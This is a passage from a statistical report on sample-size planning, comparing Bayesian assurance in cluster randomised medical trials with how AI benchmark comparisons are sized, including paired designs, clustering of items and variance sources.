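Alhussain and Oakley repeated the calculation with the standard deviation fixed at 0.24 in both arms, then at 0.8, and the curves were far apart. Sample size is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the larger value requires about 11 times as many patients. By the normal approximation, 80% scaled assurance takes roughly 10 patients per arm at 0.24 and a little over 100 at 0.8. Both values lie within the expert's range, so a planner who picked either one could make the trial several times too small or too large.

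The same priors can help plan a trial in stages. Alhussain and Oakley simulated small first trials and counted a trial as informative if it left the probability of a benefit above 95% or below 5%. Under the pessimistic expert's priors, the chance of an informative result was about 20% with five patients per arm, 50% with 10, 70% with 20 and 90% with 40. A sponsor could use these figures to decide whether a cheap first trial would be informative often enough to justify the delay.

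### Trials that also use a Bayesian analysis

The designs so far are hybrid because they end with an ordinary significance test. Wilson (2023), in *Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomized trials using assurance*, considers cluster trials in which the final analysis is Bayesian too. The analyst combines a prior with the trial's data to obtain a posterior distribution, and the trial succeeds if the posterior probability that the treatment helps is high enough, for example at least 95%.

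Such a trial has two priors. Planners use the design prior to predict the trial's result, so it should contain the best available information. The analysis prior is usually vague, so that the result depends mainly on the data and readers can accept it without sharing the planners' optimism.

No simple formula gives the power of this analysis, so Wilson simulates complete trials from the design prior, as O'Hagan, Stevens and Campbell do. Wilson replaces their significance test with a second simulation, the inner loop, which analyses each simulated trial with the analysis prior. The inner loop uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which produces a long series of draws from the posterior distribution. The trial counts as a success if a large enough share of those draws shows a benefit.

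In a test with 10 clusters, a search using 1,000 simulated trials with 1,000 draws each took about a minute but found the correct sample size only 55% of the time. Wilson recommends repeating the search 35 times and taking the most common answer, which took just over half an hour. This is slower than averaging a formula, but the delay is negligible for a trial that will last several years.

The choice of a vague analysis prior can affect a trial's result. Wilson analysed simulated data with six different vague priors for the variances. With 250 or 500 patients, the choice made practically no difference. With 120 patients in 12 clusters, the posterior probability of a benefit ranged from 83% to 91% depending on the prior, because 12 clusters provide little information about how clusters vary. The choice of prior could therefore determine whether a result near the threshold passes.

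### Why a prior on the effect can shrink the trial

Wilson also applied the method to ICONS. The sample sizes are smaller than in the earlier tables because the test is one-sided, with a threshold of 1.645 instead of 1.96.

| Method | 40 stroke units | 48 stroke units | 50 stroke units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 360 | 336 | 350 |
| Hybrid assurance, target difference fixed | 480 | 432 | 400 |
| Hybrid assurance, prior on the effect as well | 240 | 240 | 200 |
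| Assurance with a Bayesian analysis, same priors | 240 | 192 | 200 |

Uncertainty about the nuisance parameters increases the sample size, as before. Adding a prior on the effect then halves it. This prior has a mean of 3.5 points and a standard deviation of 0.9, so most of its probability is on effects larger than the target of 2.52. (Wilson gives the probability of exceeding the target as 75%, but a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation gives 86%.) Other things being equal, detecting an effect of 3.5 takes about half as many patients as detecting one of 2.52.

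The Bayesian analysis itself reduced the sample size only slightly. For every number of units Wilson tried, from 40 to 50, it saved at most one patient per unit compared with the hybrid design that used the same priors. This is expected when the analysis prior is vague, because requiring a 95% posterior probability of benefit is then nearly the same as requiring a significant result in a one-sided 5% test.

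At the planners' original ICC of 0.028, the smaller trial of 240 patients in 40 units would have about 70% power to detect a difference of exactly 2.52 points, compared with 81% for 360 patients. If the planners consider 2.52 points worth detecting, they are accepting a greater risk of missing it because they expect a larger difference. The saving in patients also depends on how confident they are in that expectation. With a prior mean of 3.5, it disappears once the prior's standard deviation reaches about 1.8.

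### A prior on the effect can also enlarge the trial

In the 2025 paper of almost the same name, Aloufi, Wilson and colleagues extended the method to yes-or-no outcomes. MCMC is especially slow for these, so they tried integrated nested Laplace approximations (INLA), which calculate an approximate posterior distribution directly and remove the inner loop. In simulated trials with 8 or 12 clusters, INLA was about as accurate as a long MCMC run. Aloufi and colleagues recommend INLA for all cluster trials with yes-or-no outcomes. For continuous outcomes, they recommend it only for trials with more than 500 patients, because MCMC is faster in smaller ones.

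Aloufi and colleagues then redesigned SPEEDY, a trial in which ambulance crews can take suitable stroke patients directly to a hospital that performs thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a blocked artery. The clusters are 150 ambulance stations. The two main outcomes are the time until thrombectomy and the share of patients who receive it, and the trial's planners had calculated a sample size for each with 90% power. Aloufi's team asked the trial's two leaders for their beliefs and calculated the sizes needed for 90% assurance.

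| Outcome | Patients by power | Patients by assurance, expert 1 | Patients by assurance, expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to thrombectomy | 564 | 150 | 150 |
| Share receiving thrombectomy | 894 | 4,800 | 1,650 |

For the time outcome, the power calculation used a target saving of 30 minutes, but the experts expected average savings of 120 and 60 minutes. The assurance calculation therefore gave a sample size of only 150 patients, one per station, which is the minimum for 150 stations. The ICC has no effect at that size, because no two patients share a cluster. But if the true saving were only 30 minutes and the standard deviation were 120 minutes, as the planners assumed, 150 patients would give about 45% power.

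For the share of patients treated, the priors suggest that assurance required larger sizes because the experts were uncertain about the effect. Aloufi and colleagues instead attribute the larger sizes to the experts' pessimism, but the experts' average expectations were close to what the planners had assumed. The planners assumed an increase from 13.2% to 21.6%, which is about 0.59 in log-odds, the scale the statistical model uses for the effect. The experts' averages were 0.54 and 0.60. Expert 1's prior has a standard deviation of 0.36, which leaves a 93% chance that the scheme increases the share at all, so a target of 90% is very close to the highest assurance possible. Assurance reached about 87% with 25 patients per station, or 3,750 in all, and raising it to 90% required more than 1,000 additional patients.

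## How are AI evaluations sized today?

Many AI evaluations have no sample-size calculation. Evaluators often run a benchmark at the length its creators chose. Pilditch (2026) notes in *Knowing When to Stop* that they also often test every item the same number of times, even after the estimates are precise. The published sample-size calculations use classical power, with a single value for each variance.

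### Miller's formula for two models

A common starting point is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which gives the number of items needed to compare two models, A and B, that attempt the same items:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

This is the trial formula again, with the second bracket in place of V. The terms are:

- n is the number of independent items.
- δ is the target difference, which Miller calls the minimum detectable effect.
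- z_α/2 and z_β are the constants from the normal curve, 1.96 and 0.84 for 80% power at the two-sided 5% level.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts that each model makes at each item.
- σ²_A and σ²_B measure how much each model's score on an item varies from one attempt to the next, averaged over the items.
- ω² is the interaction variance, which measures how much the true difference between the models varies from item to item.

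To define ω² exactly, let x be the average score that a model would get on an item over endless attempts. Then

ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)

The covariance between two models' scores is large when both do worse on the same items. Taking the difference item by item cancels that shared difficulty, so a paired comparison usually needs fewer items than a comparison of two separate averages.

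Miller treats the items as a random draw from an unlimited pool of similar questions. NIST calls performance across such a pool "generalized accuracy" and performance on the benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy". An evaluator who cares only about benchmark accuracy can drop ω² from the formula, because the choice of items then adds no error, and can make the comparison as precise as they like by having the models attempt each item more times. When the target is generalized accuracy, repeating the same items doesn't reduce ω², which limits how precise the comparison can become.

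Miller's worked example has no variation between attempts and uses the same target difference and variance as the plug-in calculation in the earlier three-value example, so it also needs 969 items. Miller suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. These calculations, done for this report with the same formula, show that the required number of items depends heavily on the assumed variances.

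| Assumptions | Items needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|
| ω² = 1/9, no variation between attempts (Miller's example) | 969 |
| ω² = 1/12, no variation between attempts | 727 |
| ω² = 1/9, σ² = 1/6 for each model, one attempt each | 3,876 |
| ω² = 1/9, σ² = 1/6 for each model, ten attempts each | 1,260 |

The second row corrects a slip in Miller, who derives an ω² of 1/9 from two models whose item scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Each variance is then 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so ω² is 1/12. A value of 1/9 would require a correlation of 1/3. The slip is on the cautious side, but it shows that a plausible figure for ω² can change the size of an evaluation by a quarter.

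The third row matters more in practice. Its value of 1/6 comes from another of Miller's examples, in which answers are right or wrong and the models' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one attempt per question, a 1,000-question benchmark would then be about a quarter of the size needed to detect a 3-point difference.

Miller uses these last variances to show how much repeated attempts help. GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of hard science questions, has 198 items. With that many items, raising the number of attempts at each from one to ten lowers the smallest difference the evaluation can reliably detect from about 13 points to 7.5. Further attempts add little, because even an unlimited number would lower it only to about 6.6 points.

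According to Miller, planners can estimate the three variances from previous evaluation data if the models attempted each item several times. An appendix gives versions of the variances for items that come in related groups, also estimated from earlier data. Both kinds of estimate go into the formula as single numbers, and the result does not depend on whether they came from 50 items or 5,000.

### What newer tools add

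*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free software library that applies much of Miller's advice. Given a table of each model's score on each item, the library computes confidence intervals and runs paired significance tests. It can also resample whole groups of related items so that the intervals account for clustering. It corrects for multiple comparisons, because comparing many pairs of models will produce some "significant" differences by chance.

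To demonstrate the correction, Chandrahas compared the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. The models' answers to individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

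Correcting for multiple comparisons can also increase the number of items an evaluation needs. The strictest threshold in this kind of correction is 5% divided by the number of comparisons. With 36 comparisons, reaching 80% power at that threshold takes about twice as many items as it does for a single comparison at the 5% level.

The library's planning function is less developed than its tests. By default it uses a formula for two unrelated proportions, which ignores the benefit of pairing. For models with accuracies of 80% and 83%, such a formula gives about 2,630 items, whereas a paired comparison would need about 860 if exactly one model is right on 10% of the items. Users can instead run a simulation and enter the share of items whose difficulty the two models have in common. Chandrahas warns that this option is only indicative. It still uses a single assumed value for that share, with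 no prior.

*PolyRoute* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 322 items in twelve languages, on which each answer is right or wrong. With one attempt per item, the difference between two systems on an item is 1, 0 or −1. The variance of this difference is close to the discordance rate, which is the share of items on which exactly one system is right. The paper assumes several discordance rates, and the table gives the smallest difference, in percentage points, that a paired comparison can detect at each rate with 80% power at the stricter 1% significance level.

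| Discordance rate | Whole benchmark, 322 items | One language, 26 items |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.3 | 11.6 |
| 6% | 4.7 | 16.4 |
| 12% | 6.6 | 23.2 |
| 25% | 9.5 | 33.5 |

The five best fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of the items on average, which puts the smallest detectable difference between them at 3.6 points. The largest gap between any two of them is 2.8 points, so the benchmark can't reliably rank them. For single languages, every figure in the last column exceeds the rate at which the systems disagree, which is the largest gap two systems can have. At these rates, 26 items are too few to detect any real gap with 80% power, and the benchmark sensibly has no per-language ranking.

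A table like this shows how much the required number of items depends on the unknown variance. For a target difference of 5 points at the same settings, an evaluation needs about 280 items if the discordance rate is 6% and about 1,170 if it is 25%. A planner still has to choose one rate, whereas assurance would average power over the rates.

Other planners take the variance from past results on the same benchmark. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates how many items an evaluator needs to show that a compressed model, shrunk to make it cheaper to run, is within 2 points of the original's accuracy. The evaluator needs 2,164 items for MMLU but only 749 for GPQA, although GPQA is the harder test. The number depends on churn, which is how often compression changes the result on an item, and not on how difficult the items are. These figures are for demonstrating equivalence,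 so they don't apply directly to detecting a difference, but they show that a benchmark's average score is a poor guide to the variance of a paired comparison.

For rare failures, the assumed failure rate largely determines the variance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the power of eight safety test suites to detect a halving of the rate of harmful responses. If the original rate is 1%, power ranges from 14.9% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100. Reaching 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test. If the original rate were 8%, the same formula would give about 430 prompts per model.

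### What official guidance asks for

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to balance statistical power against cost when they choose how many items and attempts to use. It suggests running a small trial first, mainly to limit costs. It doesn't explain how to obtain the variance that a power analysis needs, or what to do if that variance is uncertain.

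The Network also advises evaluators who adjust prompts and settings to get the best from a model to do so on one part of the items and report results only from another. This can greatly reduce the effective size of a benchmark. As a starting point, the Network suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final evaluation, so a benchmark of 1,000 items would supply 200 to 300 for the reported comparison. With Miller's variance of 1/9, the smallest detectable difference would rise from about 3 points to between 5.4 and 6.6. A power analysis based on all 1,000 items would therefore understate the smallest difference the evaluation could detect.

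The Network's document builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST that was open for public comment until March 31, 2026. A separate NIST report on statistical models is more relevant to the variance problem. It uses results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks to demonstrate regression models that split the variance into variance between questions and variance within them. Planners need this split to choose between adding questions and adding attempts at each question, but NIST presents the regression models as a way to analyse results after the evaluation.

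### A plan that counted attempts as independent

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) gives an unusually full account of a sample-size calculation that went wrong. The experiment tested whether the format of a reviewer's comments affects how well AI models correct code. Seven models attempted 36 tasks, each a short or long program with planted errors. In one arm, the model received a plain list of the changes to make. In the other, each comment gave a line number and quoted the code it referred to. An attempt counted as correct if the corrected program passed every check.

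Lamberti based the size on a pilot in which the seven models each attempted six tasks once per arm, giving 42 pairs of attempts. The new format raised the average score (the share of checks passed) by 0.119, and the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.309. With these figures, a standard formula gave 55 pairs per model. A second calculation, for the share of fully correct attempts, gave 92 attempts per arm.

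The task bank contained 36 tasks, so Lamberti used the result to choose the number of attempts at each task. The calculation gave two, or 72 pairs per model, which was enough for the first figure but not the second. Lamberti ran 13 per task, for 468 pairs per model and 6,552 attempts in all.

The mistake was to treat the pairs as independent. If the new format helps a model with a task once, it will often help with the same task again. The 13 attempts at each task therefore form a cluster, and can add much less information than 13 new tasks would. Lamberti noticed this and changed the analysis to use one average difference per task. The results then rested on 36 differences per model, a sample size that was not based on any calculation.

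The next table gives Lamberti's figures for correctness. The ICC is for the paired differences within a task. The last column is this report's own calculation from the smallest detectable differences.

| Model | ICC | Design effect | Smallest detectable difference with 36 tasks | Tasks needed to detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-coder 30B | 0.95 | 12.4 | 20.8 points | about 150 |
| qwen2.5-coder 14B | 0.67 | 9.0 | 19.3 points | about 130 |
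| gemma4 26B | 0.36 | 5.4 | 14.2 points | about 70 |
| llama3.1 8B | 0.11 | 2.4 | 6.8 points | about 18 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.14 | 2.7 | 2.5 points | under 10 |
| gemma3 27B | 0.14 | 2.7 | 2.5 points | under 10 |

For qwen3-coder, a design effect of 12.4 means that 468 pairs gave about as much information as 38 independent ones, barely more than the number of tasks. The seventh model, Claude Opus, was correct on every attempt in both arms, so its differences had no variance. The low figures for Sonnet and gemma3 could mislead, because the format hardly changed how often either model was correct, and a real effect of 10 points would probably vary more between tasks than the small differences in these data.

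The effects behind the main findings were large enough to detect. Four of the five models that Lamberti ran locally gained between 9.2 and 30.6 points, more than the smallest difference detectable for each. In a follow-up experiment on 18 tasks, more detailed wording appeared to raise qwen3-coder's share of correct attempts by 27.6 points, but the smallest detectable difference was 34.9 points, so Lamberti could neither establish an effect of that size nor rule it out.

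Averaging power over a prior centred on the pilot's 0.309 would have changed the number of pairs required, but the planner could still have reached that number by repeating the same 36 tasks. Miller's formula avoids this error because it counts items and attempts separately. However, the pilot could not have supplied the variances that the formula requires. Each model attempted each pilot task only once per arm, so the data could not separate variation between tasks from variation between attempts.

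No single variance would have suited every model either. The smallest detectable differences imply that the variance of the task-level differences was about 70 times as large for qwen3-coder as for Sonnet.

### Has anyone calculated assurance for an AI evaluation?

There appears to be no published assurance calculation for an AI evaluation. Two searches of arXiv, the preprint server that carries much of the research on AI, found none. One used the term "assurance", and the other used "expected power", "probability of success" and "design priors". The searches did not systematically cover the wider web, and they could not find unpublished planning inside AI companies or government institutes. They may also have missed work that averages power over a prior without using any of these terms.

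Several papers on AI evaluation use priors for other purposes. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses one to analyse results already collected. Its prior is uniform, which treats all success rates as equally plausible at the start, and the paper leaves priors based on past runs or expert judgement to future work. Pilditch uses Bayesian models to decide when an evaluation can stop.

*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) comes closer to planning, because it uses a prior on each model's average score to decide where to spend a testing budget. It sets the variance of a single yes-or-no result at its maximum of 1/4. This is safe but can be wasteful, because for a model with 90% accuracy the assumed variance is nearly three times the true value of 0.09. The maximum also applies only to one model's score, not to how much two models' scores vary together.

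The closest uses of assurance come from medicine. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) covers studies that test how well a statistical model predicts risk in new patients. The planner puts a prior on the model's performance and chooses a sample size that is likely to give a sufficiently precise estimate of it. *Bayesian sample size determination for diagnostic accuracy studies* (2021) applies the same idea to studies that estimate how often a medical test correctly identifies people with and without a disease.

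Both methods could help an evaluator measure one AI system's accuracy to within a few points. Comparing two systems requires a prior on the variance, across items, of the difference between their scores, and neither method supplies one.

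## How does clustering in an AI evaluation differ from clustering in a trial?

In a cluster trial, each hospital gives all its patients the same treatment. This is a nested design, because each hospital belongs to only one arm. If the hospitals in one arm happen to have better nurses or healthier patients, the estimated effect includes all of that difference. A benchmark comparison usually has a crossed design, in which every model attempts every item, so most of the difficulty that the models share cancels when their scores are compared. A planner using assurance for an evaluation therefore needs a prior on a different variance than a planner of a cluster trial does.

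### What cancels when two models attempt the same items

Suppose the items come in clusters, such as questions about the same passage of text. A model's score on one attempt is then a sum of six parts:

score = model effect + cluster effect + item effect + model-by-cluster interaction + model-by-item interaction + attempt noise

- The model effect is the model's average over all the items that the evaluator might have used.
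- The cluster effect is how easy or hard the passage is for models in general.
- The item effect is how easy or hard the question is compared with others about the same passage.
- The model-by-cluster interaction is how much better or worse this model does on the passage than its average and the passage's difficulty would predict. A model trained on a lot of sports writing might have an advantage on a passage about football.
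- The model-by-item interaction is the same thing for a single question.
- Attempt noise is the variation from one run to the next.

Subtracting model B's score from model A's on the same item cancels the cluster effect and the item effect, because both are the same for the two models. This leaves the difference between the model effects, which the evaluator wants to know, plus the differences in the models' interactions and attempt noise.

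Let ω_c² be the variance of the remaining interaction from cluster to cluster, and ω_i² its variance from item to item within a cluster. With C clusters of m items, and K attempts by each model at each item, the average difference has variance

ω_c² / C + ω_i² / (Cm) + (σ²_A + σ²_B) / (CmK)

More attempts reduce only the last term. More items from the same clusters reduce the last two, and only more clusters reduce all three. If every item is its own cluster, the first two terms merge into ω²/n, giving the variance in Miller's sample-size formula.

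For a trial with C clusters of equal size, split evenly between two arms, the formula that Williamson and colleagues use becomes

4 × (between-cluster variance + within-cluster variance / m) / C

The ICC in a trial reflects the whole between-cluster variance, including differences between hospitals that have nothing to do with the treatment. The equivalent for comparing scores on a benchmark is the ICC of the score differences, not the ICC of the raw scores. It equals ω_c², the between-cluster variance of the differences, divided by the total variance of a single item's difference.

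An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A benchmark has 50 passages with 20 questions each, and two models, each about 70% accurate, attempt every question once. Their interactions and attempt noise are independent. The last two columns give each source's contribution to the squared standard error, in squared percentage points.

| Source of variation | Variance of a single attempt | One model's average score | Difference between the models |
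|---|---|---|---|
| Passage difficulty | 0.020 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Item difficulty | 0.080 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Model-by-passage interaction | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Model-by-item interaction | 0.029 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Attempt noise | 0.080 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Total | 0.210 | 6.09 | 2.58 |

The standard error is 2.5 points for one model's score and 1.6 points for the difference between the two models' scores. If the models had attempted separate sets of 50 passages, the standard error of the difference would have been 3.5 points.

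The raw ICC in this example is 0.10. If 0.009 of the variance moves from passage difficulty to the model-by-passage interaction, the raw ICC stays the same, but the standard error of the difference rises from 1.6 to 2.5 points, and the evaluator needs 2.4 times as many passages for the same precision. A planner who knew the raw ICC exactly still could not tell which case applied.

The cancellation also depends on the scale. The Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing exams, adds a model effect and an item effect on the log-odds scale and has no interaction term. Suppose model A is ahead of model B by 0.5 in log-odds on every item. A's lead is then 12 percentage points on an item that B gets right half the time, but only 2 points on an item that B gets right 95% of the time. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard items therefore has some interaction variance in its accuracy scores even if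 neither model has strengths on particular items. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) extends the Rasch model to include such strengths. It gives each model and each item a position in a shared space, and a model is more likely to answer an item correctly the closer it is to that item.

### The cancellation in real results

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 14 subjects. The analysis used a mixed model, a regression that treats some effects as random draws from a distribution. The first version, which had a random effect for the subject but none for the question, gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two language models, close to what an unpaired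 test would give. Adding a random effect for each question reduced this to 0.0130, almost the same as the 0.0128 from a paired test.

All six models had answered questions in every subject, so the difficulty of the subjects had already cancelled out and the subject effect made little difference. The difficulty of individual questions had cancelled out too, but the first version had no term for it and counted it as noise. The drop from 0.0157 to 0.0130 implies that about 31% of the variance within subjects came from question difficulty that the six models shared.

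In this case the extra precision hardly affected the conclusions. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly at the 5% level with or without pairing, and three of those five remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Pairing saved more in the data of Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. Across 40 comparisons between five models on four benchmarks, an unpaired test typically needed about 2.15 times as many items as a paired one. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is the paired one.)

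Mandujano Reyes recommends that evaluators publish the variances of the cluster and question effects. These would help someone plan an evaluation of a single model, but they cancel in a comparison between models. The regression also has no term for a model-by-subject interaction, so it can't show whether the differences between models cluster by subject.

Kotawala tested for this by comparing neighbours in the ranking of ten leading models on all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions. The subjects made almost no difference for several pairs, but the gap between the fourth and fifth models came mainly from particular subjects. Detecting a gap of that size, 6.6 points, would take 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 after allowing for subjects. Allowing for subjects also raised the number of pairs with too few questions from four to six, out of nine.

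The figure of 13,621 questions assumes that subjects keep their present average size of 859 questions, so it calls for about 16 subjects instead of 14. Adding about 1,600 questions to the existing subjects would not be enough. By the variance formula above, with subjects of equal size, the present benchmark has about 75% power to detect the 6.6-point gap. An unlimited number of questions in the same 14 subjects would raise this only to about 76%.

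The result also depends on what counts as a cluster. Kotawala found that five of the nine pairs had too few questions after splitting each subject in half, and that all nine did after grouping questions by difficulty. Random groups gave the original four, as they should. The difficulty groups are less convincing as clusters than the subjects, because Kotawala formed them from the same models' results.

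### The trials that a benchmark comparison resembles

Medicine also has crossed designs, and a planner can learn more from them than from ordinary cluster trials. In a multisite trial, for example, each hospital assigns some of its patients to each treatment. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Multisite or Block-Randomized Trials*, a guide from a network of political scientists, warns against confusing multisite trials with cluster trials.

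Each hospital in a multisite trial has both treated and control patients, so its general level of outcomes cancels in the comparison, but the treatment effect may still vary between hospitals. *Statistical Power and Optimal Design for Multisite Randomized Trials* (Raudenbush and Liu, 2000) gives a variance for the average effect with the same structure as the one for benchmarks. The variance of the effect between hospitals replaces ω_c², and only adding hospitals can reduce its contribution to the variance of the average effect.

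Raudenbush and Liu compared two ways of expanding a trial to 1,600 patients. When they kept four sites and added patients at each, power levelled off below 100%. When they kept 20 patients per site and added sites, power kept rising towards 100%. They add that the average effect becomes less informative as the effect varies more between sites, because a small average benefit could hide harm at some of them. Similarly, a model's two-point average lead could hide subjects in which it is far behind.

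Another similar design is the cluster crossover trial, in which each hospital uses one treatment for a period and then switches to the other. *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design* (Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) calculated the size needed for a trial measuring length of stay in intensive care. A crossover trial would need 27 intensive care units for two years, while an ordinary cluster trial would need 196 for one year. Australia and New Zealand have only 37 such units at major hospitals.

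The saving depends on how stable each unit is over time. Patients treated in the same unit had a correlation of 0.038 if they were treated in the same year and 0.032 if they were treated in different years. The difference between these correlations reflects how much units change over time, which is the part of the variation between units that doesn't cancel. If the correlation across years had been 0.010, the crossover trial would have needed 77 units. Arnup and colleagues knew of only two publications that reported this correlation, so planners of crossover trials also had very little evidence on the variance they needed, despite having plenty on one that cancels.

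The trial design closest to an AI evaluation is a crossover trial in which the same patients take part in both periods. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* explains that this design removes the variation between patients as well as between clusters. But the patients bring the effects of the first treatment into the second period. In an AI evaluation, a model normally starts each item afresh, and nothing carries over from one model's attempt at an item to another's.

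### When nothing cancels

Some evaluations measure a single model, for example to check whether it has reached a capability level that would require stronger safeguards. There is no second score to subtract, so the cluster and item effects remain and the raw ICC matters again.

Miller measured how much clustering increases the standard error of a single model's score on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 when clustering was taken into account. With the smaller figure, a score two points above a threshold would appear to be more than four standard errors above it, when it was only about one and a half. Clustering increased the standard error by 88% on MGSM, a set of translated maths problems, and by only 10% on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per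 passage.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) discusses a hypothetical threshold of 25% correct answers on a benchmark for a risky capability. It notes that few people would call a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% dangerous, and argues that such decisions should account for the uncertainty in the score. For someone planning an evaluation, that uncertainty includes whether the chosen passages happen to be easy or hard.

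The same distinction appears when AI models do the rating. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), several models rated the same patients. A model's general tendency to give high depression ratings doesn't change how the patients rank, so only interactions involving the patient count as error when the purpose is to rank them. That tendency also counts as error when the purpose is to measure how depressed one patient is.

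When an evaluator compares a new model with a published score from a different set of items, the item and cluster effects do not cancel because each score has its own. The variances of the two scores therefore add.

### Fixed lists and samples

The variances above assume that the items represent a larger pool. What NIST calls benchmark accuracy covers only the items in the benchmark, so its only error comes from variation between attempts at the same item.

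In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), model A gets 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and neither ever changes its answers. On those 100 questions, B is better by exactly two, with no uncertainty. But if the two models' correct answers are unrelated, the difference on another 100 such questions would typically vary by about seven, so the result gives almost no evidence about which model would do better on new questions.

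Researchers disagree about whether to normally treat an evaluation's problems as a fixed list or as a sample from a wider pool. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) treats a comparison of two models on the same problems as a question about a fixed list. It reserves the wider pool for questions such as whether a training method narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Wang thinks a fixed list is appropriate only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a set of famous unsolved problems. I agree with Wang about most published comparisons, since readers usually take a higher score as evidence that a model is better at mathematics or coding in general.

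That view also has a weakness, because benchmark creators rarely draw items at random from any pool. The standard error accounts for random variation in which items are drawn, but it can't correct for a list that over-represents some kinds of task.

There is also a case in between, in which the evaluator attempts only some of the items on a fixed list. With n items chosen at random from a list of N, the interaction term is

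(1 − n/N) × ω² / n

Attempting half the list therefore halves the term compared with a sample of the same size from an unlimited pool, and attempting the whole list removes it. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) treat benchmarking this way in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*. They use earlier models' results to choose the most informative questions, and their estimate of a model's accuracy on the full list is as precise as one from up to five times as many randomly selected questions.

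The evaluator faces the same choice with clusters. If MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects represent academic subjects in general, Kotawala's figure of 13,621 questions applies. If the evaluator wants to compare models on exactly these 14 subjects, the model-by-subject interaction isn't error, and the figure is close to 432 questions. EGAP gives a similar example from political science, a series of trials whose researchers chose five to seven countries in advance.

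| Question | Variation that counts as error |
|---|---|
| Does A beat B on this exact list? | Attempt noise |
| Does A beat B on similar items from the same clusters? | Item-level interaction and attempt noise |
| Does A beat B on items from new clusters as well? | Cluster-level and item-level interaction, and attempt noise |
| Would A pass a threshold on items from new clusters? | All of the above, plus item and cluster difficulty |

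A planner has to choose a row before choosing a prior, because no prior can make up for answering the wrong question. The number of items can differ by a factor of 30 between the second and third rows, as it does for the models ranked fourth and fifth on MMLU-Pro.

### Attempts, translations and graders

In an AI evaluation, attempts are nested in items, and trials have nothing quite like them. Wang notes that a model can attempt the same item many times from the same starting point, but people can't completely forget their earlier thoughts and doctors can't undo a treatment to try it again. Attempt noise is independent between models, so it never cancels in a paired comparison. Wang found that it is usually larger there than the variation from item to item, which makes repeated attempts worthwhile.

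Each translated item belongs to two clusters, its problem and its language. MGSM has 250 maths problems in ten languages, or 2,500 items. Miller treats each problem as a cluster, but one model may also be weaker than another in Swahili whatever the problem. The variance of the difference between two models' scores then includes a model-by-problem term divided by 250 and a model-by-language term divided by only 10. If the gap between the models varied across languages with a standard deviation of 5 points, the language term alone would give a standard error of 1.6 points, and adding more problems would not reduce it. An evaluator interested only in those ten languages can leave this term out.

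Individual translations can also be faulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tests whether particular MGSM and MMLU items behave differently in one language, after accounting for that language's general difficulty. A mistranslation that lowers every model's score equally would still cancel out in a comparison between models.

Templates create a more ordinary kind of cluster. An evaluator might generate 50 versions of a word problem by changing the names and numbers. If model A has learned the method and model B hasn't, A will probably win on nearly all of them. A thousand items from 20 such templates could contain little more information than 20 independent items, in the same way that Lamberti's 13 attempts at each task added little for some models.

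Graders are usually crossed with items. If the same person or AI system grades both models' answers, a harsh grader lowers both scores, and the harshness cancels in the difference between them. A preference for one model's style does not cancel, and adding items doesn't average it out. Adding graders can, if their preferences differ. *How Many Raters Do You Need?* studies how to balance the number of items against the number of human ratings per item. When two models are close in quality, a reliable comparison needs more raters than researchers tend to use.

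The prompt can matter in the same way. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The interaction between model and prompt wording had 13.4 times the variance of that between model and item. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.018. An unlimited number of items would have raised it only to 0.021, while an unlimited number of prompt wordings would have raised it to 0.541. These figures are for probe readings and may not apply to benchmark accuracy.

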